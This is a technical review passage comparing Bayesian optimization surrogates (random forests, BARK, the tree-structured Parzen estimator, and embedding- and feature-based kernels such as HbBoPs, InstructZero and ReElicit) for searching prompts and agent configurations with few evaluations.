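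*MOCA-HESP* (2025) lists simulated annealing and local search among the usual methods for large spaces, along with alternating between discrete and continuous settings when a space has both. Bussemaker and colleagues run a genetic algorithm over the whole hierarchical space and then refine the active continuous settings of the designs it selects. CoCaBO chooses categories with bandit algorithms and uses the acquisition function only for the numerical settings. Dreczkowski and colleagues found that an exhaustive local search did best with very few evaluations and a genetic algorithm did best with more.

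An additive kernel makes the search much easier because the evaluator can maximize each part separately. For the prompts and scaffolds on the menu, this means checking 24 + 65 = 89 candidates instead of 24 × 65 = 1,560. Ma and Blaschko do this by adding up the upper confidence bounds of the nodes along each path. The sum of the nodes' standard deviations is at least as large as the standard deviation of their total, and usually larger, so this shortcut explores more than an exact calculation would. The shortcut also no longer works once the kernel includes interactions between the prompt and the scaffold.

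## The case for tree-based and density-based surrogates

With most of the kernels described so far, the evaluator decides in advance what makes two configurations similar and uses the data only to adjust a few weights. Supporters of decision trees prefer to learn from the scores which configurations belong together. *SMAC3* (Lindauer, Eggensperger and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known tool of this kind, SMAC (sequential model-based algorithm configuration). It was the first Bayesian optimization method to use a random forest as its surrogate, and researchers have used it to tune logic solvers with more than 300 settings. The tree-structured Parzen estimator, the main alternative for conditional spaces, estimates where good configurations are more common than bad ones instead of predicting scores.

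### How a forest predicts a score

A regression tree sorts the tested configurations into groups using yes-or-no questions about their settings. *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (2012) describes the version used in SMAC. At each step, the tree splits a group in two by a single setting, choosing the split that minimizes the total squared difference between the scores and the mean of their new group. The question is whether a numerical setting is below a threshold, or whether a categorical setting's value belongs to a certain set. For example, eight templates can be divided into two groups in 127 ways, but the algorithm ranks the templates by mean score and checks only the seven cuts in that ranking. The tree predicts a configuration's score as the average score in its final group, called a leaf.

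A random forest averages the predictions of many such trees. To make the trees differ, *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* chooses each split from a random half of the settings. By default, its forest has ten trees and doesn't split groups of fewer than five tests.

*Auto-WEKA* (2012) used SMAC to choose machine-learning algorithms together with their settings. The paper explains that SMAC fills inactive conditional parameters with default values, so that a tree can split on whether a parameter is active. How well this works depends on the default.

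| Scaffold | Step limit in the table | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Single call | 10 (inactive) | 25% |
| Single call | 10 (inactive) | 29% |
| Tool loop | 10 | 43% |
| Tool loop | 10 | 47% |
| Tool loop | 30 | 52% |
| Tool loop | 100 | 56% |

With two settings, each split can consider only one of them. On average, half the trees split on the scaffold, which separates the single calls (27% on average) from the loops (49.5%). The other half split on the step limit, with the best threshold between 10 and 30. This puts the single calls and the 10-step loops in one leaf (36% on average) and the longer loops in another (54%). The trees then stop because each leaf has fewer than five tests. For a 10-step loop, the forest predicts the average of 49.5% and 36%, which is 42.8%, slightly below both of the scores that such loops got.

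Trees face a version of the fill-value problem that affects kernels, but for them it has a simple solution. If the evaluator fills the inactive cells with 0, the trees that split on the step limit do best with a threshold between 0 and 10, which separates the active cells from the inactive ones. All the trees then predict 49.5% for the 10-step loop. Trees use only the order of the values, so any fill value below 10 would work equally well.

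The forest also gives the 30-step and 100-step loops the same prediction, because they share a leaf in every tree. A tree's prediction is flat within a leaf and jumps at the leaf's edges. *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* reduces the jumps by placing each threshold at random between two neighbouring tested values, so that the average over many trees approaches a straight line between them. This does not help beyond the largest tested value, where the prediction stays flat, or with unordered templates, which have no values in between.

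A forest's predictions are averages of observed scores, so they can never exceed the best observed score. In the earlier example with two templates and a tool, the overlap kernel predicted 55% for the untested combination, but no forest could predict more than 50%, the best of the three tested scores. If two changes each help and their effects add up, the forest can't predict the full benefit of combining them. A search may still test the combination, but only because the surrogate is uncertain about it.

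### Disagreement among the trees

*Algorithm Runtime Prediction* measures this uncertainty by adding two parts:

variance = average variance within the leaves + variance of the trees' predictions.

In the six-test example, with the default of 10, the two kinds of leaf that contain a 10-step loop have variances of 24 and 85, which average 55. The trees' predictions of 49.5% and 36% have a variance of 46. Together these add up to 100, so the standard deviation is 10 points, compared with 4.4 points for a 30-step loop. The expected improvement over the best score of 56% is 0.43 points for the 10-step loop and 0.39 for the 30-step loop. A search would therefore test the 10-step loop first, only because half the trees put it in the same leaf as the single calls.

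Disagreement among trees is a rough guide to the uncertainty in a forest's prediction. *Random Forests as Statistical Procedures* (2026) distinguishes variation due to the data from variation due to the forest's random construction. It argues that no existing method estimates the variance of a finished forest's prediction at a given point, conditional on the data used to train it.

The choice of variance estimate affects how well the search performs. In *mlr3mbo*, Becker, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tuned a forest-based search on benchmark problems. They scored it on a scale where 0 matches random search with the same number of tests and 1 matches random search with a million. Using both parts of the variance instead of only the disagreement among trees raised the average score from 0.69 to 0.78. Reducing the final version's forest from 500 trees to ten lowered the score by 0.15. SMAC3,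 the current version of SMAC, uses ten trees and only the disagreement among them.

*Auto-WEKA* describes SMAC's safeguard against a misleading forest, which is to choose every second configuration at random. In a search of 30 tests, SMAC would therefore use the surrogate to choose only 15 configurations. SMAC can also save tests through racing, in which it runs a candidate on a few tasks first and continues only if the candidate might become the new best. An evaluator with 89 tasks could use racing with any surrogate.

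### The kernel inside a forest

Forests may seem to avoid assumptions about similarity, but every forest defines a kernel. For m trees, Boyne and colleagues write it as

k(x, x′) = (s² / m) Σₜ [x and x′ share a leaf in tree t].

The correlation is simply the share of trees in which the two configurations fall in the same leaf, and the kernel is valid for the same reason as the overlap kernel. For the six-test forest, the correlations are:

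| Pair | Inactive limit filled with 10 | Inactive limit filled with 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Single call and 10-step loop | 0.5 | 0 |
| Single call and 30-step loop | 0 | 0 |
| 10-step loop and 30-step loop | 0.5 | 1 |
| 30-step loop and 100-step loop | 1 | 1 |

A forest therefore does assume that similar configurations score alike, but it learns from the data what counts as similar, and it can use different rules in different regions. For example, if the template matters only for tool loops, the trees can split on it only there, and the kernel will treat all templates as interchangeable for single calls. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's results on tool calls suggest that this case may be realistic.

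This flexibility doesn't help with an untested template. Such a template belongs to none of the sets in the trees' questions, so it always takes the "no" branch, even if it is a paraphrase of the best template. Match-based kernels have the same limitation. If neighbouring prompts have unrelated scores, the trees will form groups from chance differences, as any surrogate would.

### BARK

Boyne and colleagues designed BARK to combine learned groups with the uncertainty estimates of a Gaussian process. Earlier methods first fitted a forest and then used its kernel in a Gaussian process. Boyne and colleagues object that this fits the forest to a different objective and leaves out any uncertainty about the forest itself. BARK puts a prior on the trees and accounts for many possible forests.

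Under the prior, a group at depth d splits with probability 0.95 / (1 + d)², which is 95% for the first split, 24% at the next level and 11% at the one after. About 55% of trees therefore have exactly one split, which can only describe a main effect. The prior favours scores that are mostly sums of main effects but still allows interactions.

BARK fits a forest of 50 trees using a Markov chain that makes small random changes. Each step proposes to split a leaf, merge two leaves or change the question at a node. The chance of accepting the change depends on the prior and on how probable the observed scores are under the resulting Gaussian process. BARK keeps 16 of the forests the chain visits and averages the upper confidence bound over their Gaussian processes. With 40 training points, drawing 1,000 samples took about 20 seconds, which is negligible next to the time an agent evaluation takes.

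Unlike an ordinary forest, BARK gives uncertainty estimates that grow with distance from the tested values, because it draws thresholds from a setting's whole range. It can also predict a score above the best one observed, because its Gaussian process adds up the effects of different trees instead of averaging leaf scores.

Boyne and colleagues compared BARK with six alternatives on four synthetic and four applied problems. They ran each search 20 times, starting with up to 30 random tests and continuing for 100 more. BARK consistently beat the two-step forest kernel. It did worse than another tree-based method on a function whose optimum lies in a very shallow region, which flat predictions represent badly. An ordinary Gaussian process found the best final configuration when tuning XGBoost, a machine-learning method, to recognize handwritten digits. That problem had only eight combinations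 of categories, so the search could check them all.

Some of BARK's advantage comes from how it maximizes the acquisition function. On problems with too many combinations to check, the ordinary Gaussian process used a continuous approximation and tended to get stuck. One version of BARK performed strongly even though it drew its forests from the prior and never fitted them to the scores. But trees still did better when there were only 403 chemical compounds to choose from, few enough to check every one. BARK and an older Bayesian tree model did about equally well, both finding the best compound in fewer tests than the Gaussian process. The running example is also small enough to check in full, but it has conditional parameters, which these benchmarks lack.

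### The tree-structured Parzen estimator

The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) starts from the configurations and asks how common each one is among good results. Watanabe (2023), in *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator*, explains the steps. The method ranks the tests so far and puts a top share γ, often 10% or 15%, into a good group. It fits one probability density l(x) to the configurations in the good group and another, g(x), to the rest. Then it draws candidates from l and tests the one with the highest ratio l(x)/g(x). By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a configuration belongs in the good group is

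γl(x) / (γl(x) + (1 − γ)g(x)),

which rises with the ratio.

For a categorical setting with C options, the density spreads each test's weight over all of them, giving 1 − b to the option it tried and b/(C − 1) to each of the others. Optuna, a widely used optimization package, sets b = (C − 1)/(N + C) for a group of N tests, so less weight goes to the other options as results accumulate. A uniform prior, which counts as one extra test, keeps untested options possible.

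Suppose an evaluator has run 20 tests on the menu, with γ = 0.15, so the best three form the good group. Two of these used a tool loop and one used a planner. With three scaffolds and three good tests, b is 1/3, and each good test gives weight 2/3 to its own scaffold and 1/6 to each of the others. The density of tool loops among the good results is (1/3 + 2/3 + 2/3 + 1/6)/4 = 0.46, where the first 1/3 comes from the prior.

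| Scaffold | Good tests | Other tests | l | g | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 0 | 8 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Tool loop | 2 | 5 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 1.52 |
| Planner | 1 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 1.31 |

The original version of TPE does this for each setting separately and multiplies the ratios. Suppose both good tool loops used template 1, as did two planners that scored poorly. The good planner used template 5, as did two poor single calls. The remaining 13 tests used the other six templates, two or three times each. The multivariate version builds its densities from whole configurations, so it can account for which settings occurred together.

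| Combination | Ratio, settings independent | Ratio, multivariate |
|---|---|---|
| Tool loop, template 1 | 3.0 | 7.8 |
| Planner, template 1 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| Tool loop, template 5 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Planner, template 5 | 1.8 | 5.1 |

The independent version puts in second place the planner with template 1, although that combination did poorly in both of its tests. It estimates a 31% chance that the combination belongs in the good group, while the multivariate version estimates 11%.

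In its basic form, TPE uses only whether a score falls above or below a threshold. A scoring fault that takes 40 points off a mediocre configuration therefore does no harm, whereas it could badly distort the lengthscales of a Gaussian process. But TPE doesn't estimate how high an untested configuration might score. As Watanabe notes, it favours configurations that are likely to beat the threshold, even if only slightly, and so tends to stay near earlier successes.

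### Inactive settings and the group option

The independent version handles conditional parameters easily. It can build the densities for the step limit from the tool loops alone, since no setting's density depends on any other setting. The multivariate version needs a value for every setting, so it can't work directly on a conditional space. Optuna's group option, as Watanabe describes it, avoids this problem by running a separate TPE for each set of active settings, using only the tests with exactly that set.

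The menu has nine such sets, because each of the three scaffolds can be used with no fine-tuning, LoRA or full fine-tuning. Thirty tests spread evenly would leave three or four per set, and with γ at 10%, each good group would contain a single test. Results for a template without fine-tuning would not influence the search's choices with LoRA. With so few tests, an evaluator must either ignore interactions or divide the data nine ways. A forest avoids this choice because its trees can split on the template first and group tests from different scaffolds together.

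Watanabe measured how much these options matter by running 1,024 versions of TPE on 51 problems, with 200 tests per search and ten repetitions. The multivariate version did better on nearly all of them. Setting b to zero for categories, as the package Hyperopt does, almost never gave a result in the top 5%, because the search settled too early on one category. None of the problems had conditional parameters, so these results don't show whether the group option is worth the extra data it needs.

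### Numbered prompts in DSPy

One of the main uses of TPE on prompts is in DSPy, a framework for building programs out of several language-model calls. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIPRO, the predecessor of DSPy's MIPROv2 optimizer. MIPRO first runs the program on training questions and collects the successful runs into several sets of worked examples. A language model then writes candidate instructions for each step of the program, using summaries of the data and the code.

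From then on, the search represents each step of the program only by two numbers, one identifying its instruction and the other its example set. Optuna's multivariate TPE chooses a combination, MIPRO scores it on a small random batch of questions, and TPE updates its densities with the result. At regular intervals, MIPRO runs the combination with the best average so far on the full training set. At the end, it returns the combination that scored highest in these full runs.

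Numbering the candidates makes the search simple, but it discards the meaning of the text. If instructions 3 and 7 are paraphrases and instruction 4 is completely different, a good result for instruction 3 raises the density of 4 and 7 by the same amount. The surrogate can learn which instructions work well with which example sets, but it can't learn that short instructions do better or that two candidates are nearly the same. The search is also limited to the candidates it started with, which Opsahl-Ong and colleagues list as a shortcoming.

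They tested the surrogate directly by searching for the best example sets with both TPE and random search, leaving the instructions unchanged. The model was Llama 3 8B, each search had a budget equal to 20 to 50 full evaluations, and the scores are averages over five runs.

| Task | Random search | TPE |
|---|---|---|
| ScoNe (logic puzzles with negation) | 75.4 | 77.4 |
| HotPotQA (questions that need two articles) | 45.8 | 46.2 |
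| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 37.2 | 37.6 |

The surrogate added little here, because only the difference on ScoNe was statistically significant, and random search scored higher on that task's development set (69.6 to 67.4).

The full version of MIPRO, which searches over instructions and example sets together, beat the other methods on five of seven tasks. Its largest lead over random search was on a version of HotPotQA with extra rules about the answer format, where it scored 23.3 and random search scored 10.4. But the random search chose only among example sets, and examples alone can't easily convey such rules. Searching over instructions alone reached 14.6. The experiment shows that instructions are worth including in the search, but it doesn't separate their contribution from the surrogate's.

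### Trees, densities and Gaussian processes compared

In the most recent comparison on conditional spaces, Becker and colleagues ran their own forest, SMAC3's forest and Optuna's TPE on 14 problems of tuning machine-learning models, with 5 to 38 settings. They repeated each search 30 times, with 20 + 40√d tests for d settings, or 110 to 267 tests per search. No two methods differed significantly. TPE started better than SMAC3 but fell behind in the second half of the search.

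All three methods may still be much better than random search. In the tuning experiments, with 80 more tests per search, Becker and colleagues' forest reached 0.82 on their scale, most of the way to matching a million random tests. But they had tuned it on the same problems, which may have inflated the result. The problems also return the same score every time, whereas pass rates on 89 tasks vary between runs. And seven of the 14 are also on the paper's list of purely numerical problems, so the evidence about conditional parameters is weaker than it looks.

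Becker and colleagues left out two leading Gaussian-process tools, Ax and HEBO, because neither supports conditional spaces without extra work. On purely numerical problems, where they could include both tools, the Gaussian-process methods did best, and SMAC3's forest and TPE were significantly worse than Becker and colleagues' own Gaussian process. In Watanabe's comparison, with 200 tests per search, HEBO also beat Watanabe's improved TPE, except on problems with 30 settings. HEBO took 2.5 hours to choose 200 configurations on those problems, or 45 seconds per choice, which is trivial when each test takes hours.

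Neither comparison shows how a forest would do against a Gaussian process with one of the conditional kernels described earlier. The closest evidence is Ma and Blaschko's network-compression test, which found no significant difference between SMAC and their additive kernel.

Most of these searches are also far longer than an evaluator can usually run. Becker and colleagues' formula gives 159 tests for the flat table's twelve columns, which would take about four months at Sengupta and Wang's limit of ten a week. With 30 tests, Optuna would by default choose the first ten configurations at random. While it chose the other 20, its good group would contain only one to three configurations, and noise of around five points in each score could easily change which ones.

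## The case for modelling prompts through their features

When a search represents each prompt by an index number, as MIPRO does, its surrogate can't distinguish a paraphrase from an unrelated instruction. Some researchers think scores look erratic partly because people compare prompts by their labels or characters, while scores vary smoothly with what the model is told to do. "Explain, then answer" and "Answer, then explain" contain the same three words, but only the first lets the model reason before it answers. "Work through the problem before you give a result" shares almost no text with the first prompt but should have much the same effect. A kernel that compares characters would group the first two prompts, while one that compares a feature, such as whether reasoning comes before the answer, would group the first and third.

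Some description of the prompts always makes their scores perfectly smooth, because a rule could place each prompt at a position equal to its score. Applying that rule requires testing every prompt, so the case for modelling features depends on whether an evaluator can find a useful description from the text and a few dozen scores. A search that writes new prompts also needs a way to turn a point chosen by the acquisition function back into text.

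### Searching over fixed embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a language encoder computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings usually have similar embeddings. *Searching for Optimal Solutions with LLMs via Bayesian Optimization* (Agarwal, Arivazhagan and colleagues, 2025) introduced BOPRO, which fits a Gaussian process to the embeddings of earlier solutions and maximizes the acquisition function over the embedding space. The resulting vector usually doesn't correspond to any text, so BOPRO finds the earlier solutions with the most similar embeddings and prompts a language model with them to generate new ones.

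One test of BOPRO is Semantle, a game in which the player guesses a hidden word and learns only how similar each guess is to it. Suppose the hidden word is "wordsmith". A greedy search would show the model its best guesses so far, "word" and "sentence". BOPRO might instead choose a region near "lock" and "metal", which could lead to "locksmith" and then "wordsmith".

Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this way of producing text is imprecise. If the model keeps repeating an earlier solution, BOPRO records that solution's score at the point BOPRO was aiming for instead of at the solution's actual embedding. They found that this reduced repetition, but it also records some scores at the wrong points.

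With Llama 3.1 8B, BOPRO found the hidden word in 67% to 77% of Semantle games, depending on the acquisition function, while repeated sampling from a fixed prompt found it in 14%. Semantle is close to a best case for assuming smoothness, because its score is itself a similarity between embeddings, although a different encoder computes it.

*An Exploratory Study of Bayesian Prompt Optimization for Test-Driven Code Generation* (Tomar, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to prompts for writing code. Its method, BODE-GEN, also uses a second language model to move between embeddings and prompts. To cope with the many dimensions, it uses random projections and a prior that scales with the number of dimensions. On HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, BODE-GEN did better than fixed prompts and manual prompt engineering. This comparison doesn't show what the surrogate adds, because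 trying several prompts without one might also have done better than those baselines.

### Near-identical texts with different scores

BOPRO failed on a third kind of task, where the model must infer a rule from rows of numbers and write a program that applies it. On 130 hard puzzles, it did worse than both greedy search and repeated sampling. Agarwal and colleagues compared pairs of candidate programs and found that many with nearly the same embedding had very different scores, such as two programs that differ in a single inequality sign. In Semantle, by contrast, words with similar embeddings had similar scores.

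Changes in prompt format raise much the same problem as that inequality sign. In one of Sclar and colleagues' examples, removing two colons moved accuracy by dozens of points, yet an encoder that captures meaning should give both versions of the prompt nearly the same embedding.

Suppose two formats of one prompt are 0.05 apart in the embedding space and two paraphrases are 0.5 apart. With a lengthscale of 0.5, the squared-exponential kernel gives the formats a correlation of 0.995 and the paraphrases 0.61. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the surrogate model implies a typical difference of about one point between the formats. If they differ by 20, fitting can attribute the gap to noise or shorten the lengthscale. Lowering the formats' correlation to 0.5 requires a lengthscale of 0.042, at which the paraphrases' correlation is almost zero. A few such pairs of formats could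 therefore stop the surrogate from learning anything about wording.

One remedy is to record the format separately from the wording. *Hyperband-based Bayesian Optimization for Black-box Prompt Selection* (Schneider, Wistuba and colleagues, 2024) left formatting out of its experiments but suggests adding it as a categorical variable, with values such as JSON and Markdown. A product kernel could then lower the correlation between prompts that differ in format while keeping a long lengthscale for wording. This helps only with the elements of a format that the evaluator records.

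### Learning the features from the scores

Schneider and colleagues developed HbBoPs, which learns features while it searches. It chooses from a fixed list of 250 prompts, made by combining five instructions with 50 sets of worked examples. Because it doesn't write new prompts, it can calculate the expected improvement for every prompt on the list.

HbBoPs uses the encoder BERT to turn each instruction and each example set into 768 numbers. Small neural networks compress each of these to 32 numbers, and another network combines the results into ten features. An ordinary kernel compares prompts by these features. HbBoPs adjusts the networks' weights and the kernel's lengthscales together to make the observed scores as probable as possible.

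HbBoPs also saves model calls with a scheduler called Hyperband, which tests many prompts on a few questions, drops the worse half, doubles the number of questions for the rest and repeats. It does this several times, starting with a different number of questions each time, in case the smallest number is too few to judge a prompt by.

Schneider and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks with three models, repeating each search 30 times. Each search could use as many model calls as 25 full tests require. On their error scale, 0 is the best prompt on the list and 1 is the worst.

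| Method | What the surrogate uses | Drops weak prompts early | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | No surrogate | No | 0.214 |
| Ordinary Gaussian process | Embedding of the whole prompt | No | 0.211 |
| MIPROv2 | Numbers of the instruction and example set | No | 0.198 |
| Gaussian process after compression | Ten principal components | No | 0.192 |
| Gaussian process with priors for many dimensions | Embedding of the whole prompt | No | 0.185 |
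| TRIPLE-SH | No surrogate | Yes | 0.159 |
| HbBoPs | Ten learned features | Yes | 0.150 |

The ordinary Gaussian process barely beat random search. This supports the common objection that high-dimensional embeddings overfit a few dozen points. Lin and colleagues also give it as a reason to avoid dense embeddings altogether.

However, the number of lengthscales to fit may matter more than the number of dimensions. The ordinary Gaussian process had to fit a separate lengthscale for each of BERT's 768 dimensions from at most 25 scores. With the same embedding, better priors lowered the error to 0.185. BOPRO used a full embedding with one shared lengthscale and did well on Semantle, where compressing the embedding to ten principal components lowered its performance by nearly 40 percentage points. Principal components keep the directions in which texts vary most, and these may have little to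 do with the score.

TRIPLE-SH also drops weak prompts early and does almost as well as HbBoPs without a surrogate, so most of HbBoPs' lead over random search seems to come from dropping weak prompts early. At the full budget, HbBoPs' median improvement in test error over TRIPLE-SH was zero or slightly negative for all three models. At a quarter of the budget, it was 4% to 7%, so the surrogate mainly helps when the search has to stop early.

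When every test used all the questions, the learned features lowered the final validation error by 38% compared with the ordinary Gaussian process, and embedding the instruction and examples separately lowered it by a further 13%.

Learned features could easily overfit too. The network that combines the two parts has 2,410 weights by itself, and HbBoPs starts fitting once four prompts have scores on the same number of questions. Schneider and colleagues checked for overfitting by training the features on 200 prompts for GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, and plotting the other 50. Prompts with similar scores lay close together under the learned features, but not under the raw embeddings or the principal components.

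That is good evidence that the features can generalize, but the conditions were easier than in a search. A search of this size never has 200 full results. The other 50 prompts also presumably recombined instructions and examples that appeared in training, so the check provides little evidence about new wording.

### Comparing prompts by their answers

*InstructZero* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compares prompts by the answers they get from the model. It searches over soft prompts, which are vectors fed to a model in place of words. Each soft prompt starts as ten numbers, and a random matrix expands it to the thousands the model needs. An open model, Vicuna 13B, receives the soft prompt with five examples of the task and writes an instruction. ChatGPT then follows that instruction on 20 validation questions.

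Every point in this space produces an instruction, which solves the problem of getting back to text. But two nearby soft prompts may produce very different instructions, so InstructZero ties its kernel to the instructions themselves. Let l be an ordinary kernel on soft prompts and L its matrix for the tested ones. Let S be the matrix of similarities between the tested instructions, such as the share of questions on which two instructions lead to the same answer. The kernel is

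k(p, p′) = l(p)ᵀ L⁻¹ S L⁻¹ l(p′),

where l(p) lists the ordinary kernel values between p and each tested soft prompt. For two tested soft prompts, this is exactly their entry in S. For an untested one, the formula fills in a similarity from the tested soft prompts around it.

If two instructions lead to the same answer on a share a of a set of questions, their accuracies on that set can differ by at most 1 − a. For example, two instructions that agree on 18 of 20 questions can't score more than 10 percentage points apart. Smoothness is therefore guaranteed when similarity is measured by answers, but not when it is measured by text. However, the evaluator has to run both instructions to find a, and then already knows their scores. For an untested instruction, InstructZero has to rely on the distance between soft prompts and assume that accuracy varies smoothly with it.

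The formula is also poorly suited to exploration because it treats every untested score as a weighted sum of the tested ones. Without noise, the surrogate would therefore have no uncertainty about any untested soft prompt. A noise term restores some uncertainty, but that uncertainty shrinks to zero far from the tested soft prompts, where the surrogate should be least certain.

In its own tests, InstructZero still matched or beat both instructions written by ChatGPT and the same number of randomly drawn soft prompts on all 32 tasks. The comparison with random draws is more useful because it used the same models and changed only the search.

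Chen and colleagues also tried a kernel that ignored the instructions, and it did worse than the full kernel on nine of ten tasks. On negating sentences, for example, it reached 39% accuracy, compared with 80% for the full kernel. It did better only on unscrambling words, where it reached 67% and the full kernel reached 58%. The search used only 20 validation questions per task, which gives a standard error of 11 points at 50% accuracy, so luck in choosing the final instruction could explain some of the smaller gaps.

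Agarwal and colleagues got much worse results when they ran InstructZero on Semantle, where it found 4% of the hidden words, fewer than repeated sampling did. But guessing a word is a very different task from writing an instruction.

Ballew, Wang and Ren (2025), in *LLM Based Bayesian Optimization for Prompt Search*, compare prompts by their answers, even before testing them. They run every candidate on 75 control questions and give two prompts a correlation of exp(−d/2), where d is the number of questions on which their predictions differ. They then use the surrogate to choose one candidate to test on 50 other questions. Getting a candidate's predictions on the control questions therefore takes more model calls than the test that the surrogate is supposed to avoid.

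This kernel is also very sensitive to noise. If two prompts' predictions differ on four of 75 questions, their correlation falls to 0.14. Ballew and colleagues saw the accuracy of identical prompts vary by 5% to 10% between runs, and 5% of 75 questions is about four, so two runs of the same prompt can appear almost unrelated. In their tests, the method's best score was slightly below that of a competitor without a surrogate on one classification task (58.5% against 60.0%) and slightly above it on another (95.75% against 94.5%).

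### ReElicit

ReElicit, the method that Lin and colleagues at Meta developed in *Embedding by Elicitation*, uses features that people can read. After testing five starting prompts, it repeats the following steps:

1. A language model reads the task description and the tested prompts with their scores. It proposes a few features and defines what 0 and 1 mean for each. It does this five times, which gives five candidate sets of features.
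2. The model rates every tested prompt from 0 to 1 on each feature. This time its input leaves out the scores.
3. A Gaussian process predicts held-out scores from each set of ratings. ReElicit keeps the set with the lowest error, and the previous round's set also competes.
4. The acquisition function picks five target points, such as 0.85 for conciseness and 0.70 for step-by-step guidance.
5. For each target, the model writes five prompts and rates them. ReElicit keeps the closest one, and the model edits it up to five times to close the remaining gaps.
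6. The evaluator tests the five finished prompts and adds their scores to the data.

Lin and colleagues argue that modelling prompts through their features avoids both problems with embeddings. ReElicit usually settles on two or three features, few enough for a Gaussian process to handle with little data. Because the features are described in words, a language model can write a prompt to match a target without a specially trained decoder. Prompts that were closer to their targets were also more likely to beat the best score so far.

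One task was to pick the sarcastic one of two nearly identical statements. In the first round, the model proposed a feature for how strongly a prompt stresses the speaker's intent and the audience's interpretation, with the explanation that such analysis is crucial. By the fifth round, it had proposed a feature for how well a prompt avoids dwelling on intent and interpretation, with the explanation that they add needless complexity. The Gaussian process can learn from the scores whether a higher or lower value of a feature is better, so a wrong explanation does little harm. But an evaluator shouldn't take these explanations as findings about the task.

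### The bound on representation error

Lin and colleagues prove a bound on how much a poor set of features can cost. If x* is the best prompt and x is a prompt that looks nearly best under the chosen features, then

f(x*) − f(x) ≤ δ + 2BLη.

The symbols have these meanings:

- f(x) is the true score of prompt x, and x ranges over a finite set of prompts.
- η compares two ways of placing prompts in a space. An ideal embedding places them so that f is smooth, and the model's ratings give a second embedding. η is a limit on how far apart the two can place the same prompt.
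- B is a limit on the norm of f under a kernel on the ideal embedding, which is the fourth meaning of smoothness described earlier.
- L limits how quickly the kernel can separate nearby points. A kernel represents each point z by a vector φ(z), and L is a number such that ‖φ(z) − φ(z′)‖ ≤ L‖z − z′‖ for all z and z′.
- δ is a limit on the shortfall of x in an approximate version of f. This version is the closest one to f that depends only on the rated features and has a norm of at most B. In it, x scores at most δ below the best prompt.

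Using the ratings instead of the ideal embedding moves each prompt by at most η, which changes φ by at most Lη and the score by at most BLη. This error can lower the approximate score of x* and raise that of x, so it counts twice.

For a squared-exponential kernel, L is s/ℓ, where s is the standard deviation of the scores and ℓ the lengthscale. If s is 10 points, ℓ is 0.5 and B is 2, an η of 0.1 allows a loss of 8 points on top of δ. An η of 0.3 allows 24 points, which is too large for the guarantee to be of much use.

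The theorem assumes a useful value of B, and so assumes the smoothness that is in question. An evaluator also can't check η or δ without knowing every prompt's score, because the ideal embedding and the approximate scores both depend on those scores. The bound explains why better features should help, but an evaluator can't use it to estimate how far the chosen prompt is from the best one.

It also leaves out a possible benefit of using only a few features, which is that the search has less room to overfit the test questions. Nguyen, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Beginning of Heuristic Design*, include this benefit in a bound for a related problem. They compare searching over programs with searching over short descriptions of programs. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the expected loss of a search over descriptions exceeds the best possible loss by at most

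D + √(I / 2n).

Here D is the most that can be lost by replacing a program with the standard program for its description, n is the number of sample problems, and I measures how much information the chosen description carries about that sample. A direct search over programs has no D, but its I is often larger. Suppose there are 250 sample problems, and I is 4 for direct search and 1 for descriptions. The second term is then 0.089 for direct search and 0.045 for descriptions, so descriptions give the better guarantee if D is less than about 0.045. A short description of a prompt would lose details such as formatting.

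### Thirty tests on ten tasks

Lin and colleagues tested ReElicit on GSM8K, MMLU and eight reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. They evaluated the prompts on Llama 3.1 8B and used the larger Llama 3.3 70B to propose the features and write the prompts. Each search tested 30 prompts on 250 or 500 questions each and received only each prompt's overall accuracy. They repeated every search with 30 random seeds.

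They compared it with four methods, each adapted to use only overall scores. APE samples new prompts without looking at earlier results, OPRO shows the model earlier prompts with their scores, and PromptBreeder mutates and combines good prompts. The fourth, which critiques the best prompt so far, is not in the table below.

| Task | ReElicit | APE | OPRO | PromptBreeder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 76.8% | 71.9% | 65.0% | 64.3% |
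| Ambiguous pronouns | 55.1% | 51.4% | 52.4% | 51.6% |
| GSM8K | 83.3% | 83.0% | 81.8% | 83.3% |
| Adjective order | 79.6% | 77.0% | 78.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 59.5% | 56.8% | 50.8% |
| Average of all ten tasks | 58.8% | 57.3% | 56.8% | 54.0% |

ReElicit was the best method, or statistically tied with the best, on every task, although sampling prompts without any history scored 2.4 points higher on MMLU. ReElicit's average lead over APE was 1.5 points, a third of which came from Boolean expressions. These figures are based on the highest of 30 scores on the questions that guided the search, so the winning prompts would probably do slightly worse on new questions.

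To measure what Bayesian optimization contributed, Lin and colleagues replaced the acquisition function with random targets in the feature space. The final score fell by 0.7 points on average, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 0.3. The effect is real but small, and about half of the lead over APE remains with random targets. Much of that remaining lead probably arises because the language model is still given the best and worst prompts so far when it writes a new one. Leaving out the editing in step 5 lowered the score by 0.9 points.

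ReElicit needs many extra calls to the language model to propose features, rate prompts and write new ones, so Lin and colleagues claim efficiency only in the number of tests. The method suits an evaluator whose agent tests take hours, but not one whose tests are quick.

### Features chosen after seeing the scores

With so few scores, it is easy to find a feature that fits them by chance. With five tested prompts, a feature unrelated to performance still has a 10% chance of correlating with the scores more strongly than 0.8 in either direction. With five independent features like this, the chance that at least one does is 42%. ReElicit's first round also has five scores and five candidate sets, and the language model is given those scores before it proposes anything, which makes a chance fit even more likely.

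Lin and colleagues take some precautions. The ratings in step 2 don't use the scores, and the instructions recommend only one or two features when there are ten or fewer prompts. The ratings were also stable, since fewer than 4% had a standard deviation above 0.05 over three repetitions. But a model can rate a prompt consistently on a feature that has no effect on the score.

Cross-validation is likely to underestimate the error on new prompts here. In step 3, the Gaussian process doesn't use the held-out score, but the language model has already used it to define the features.

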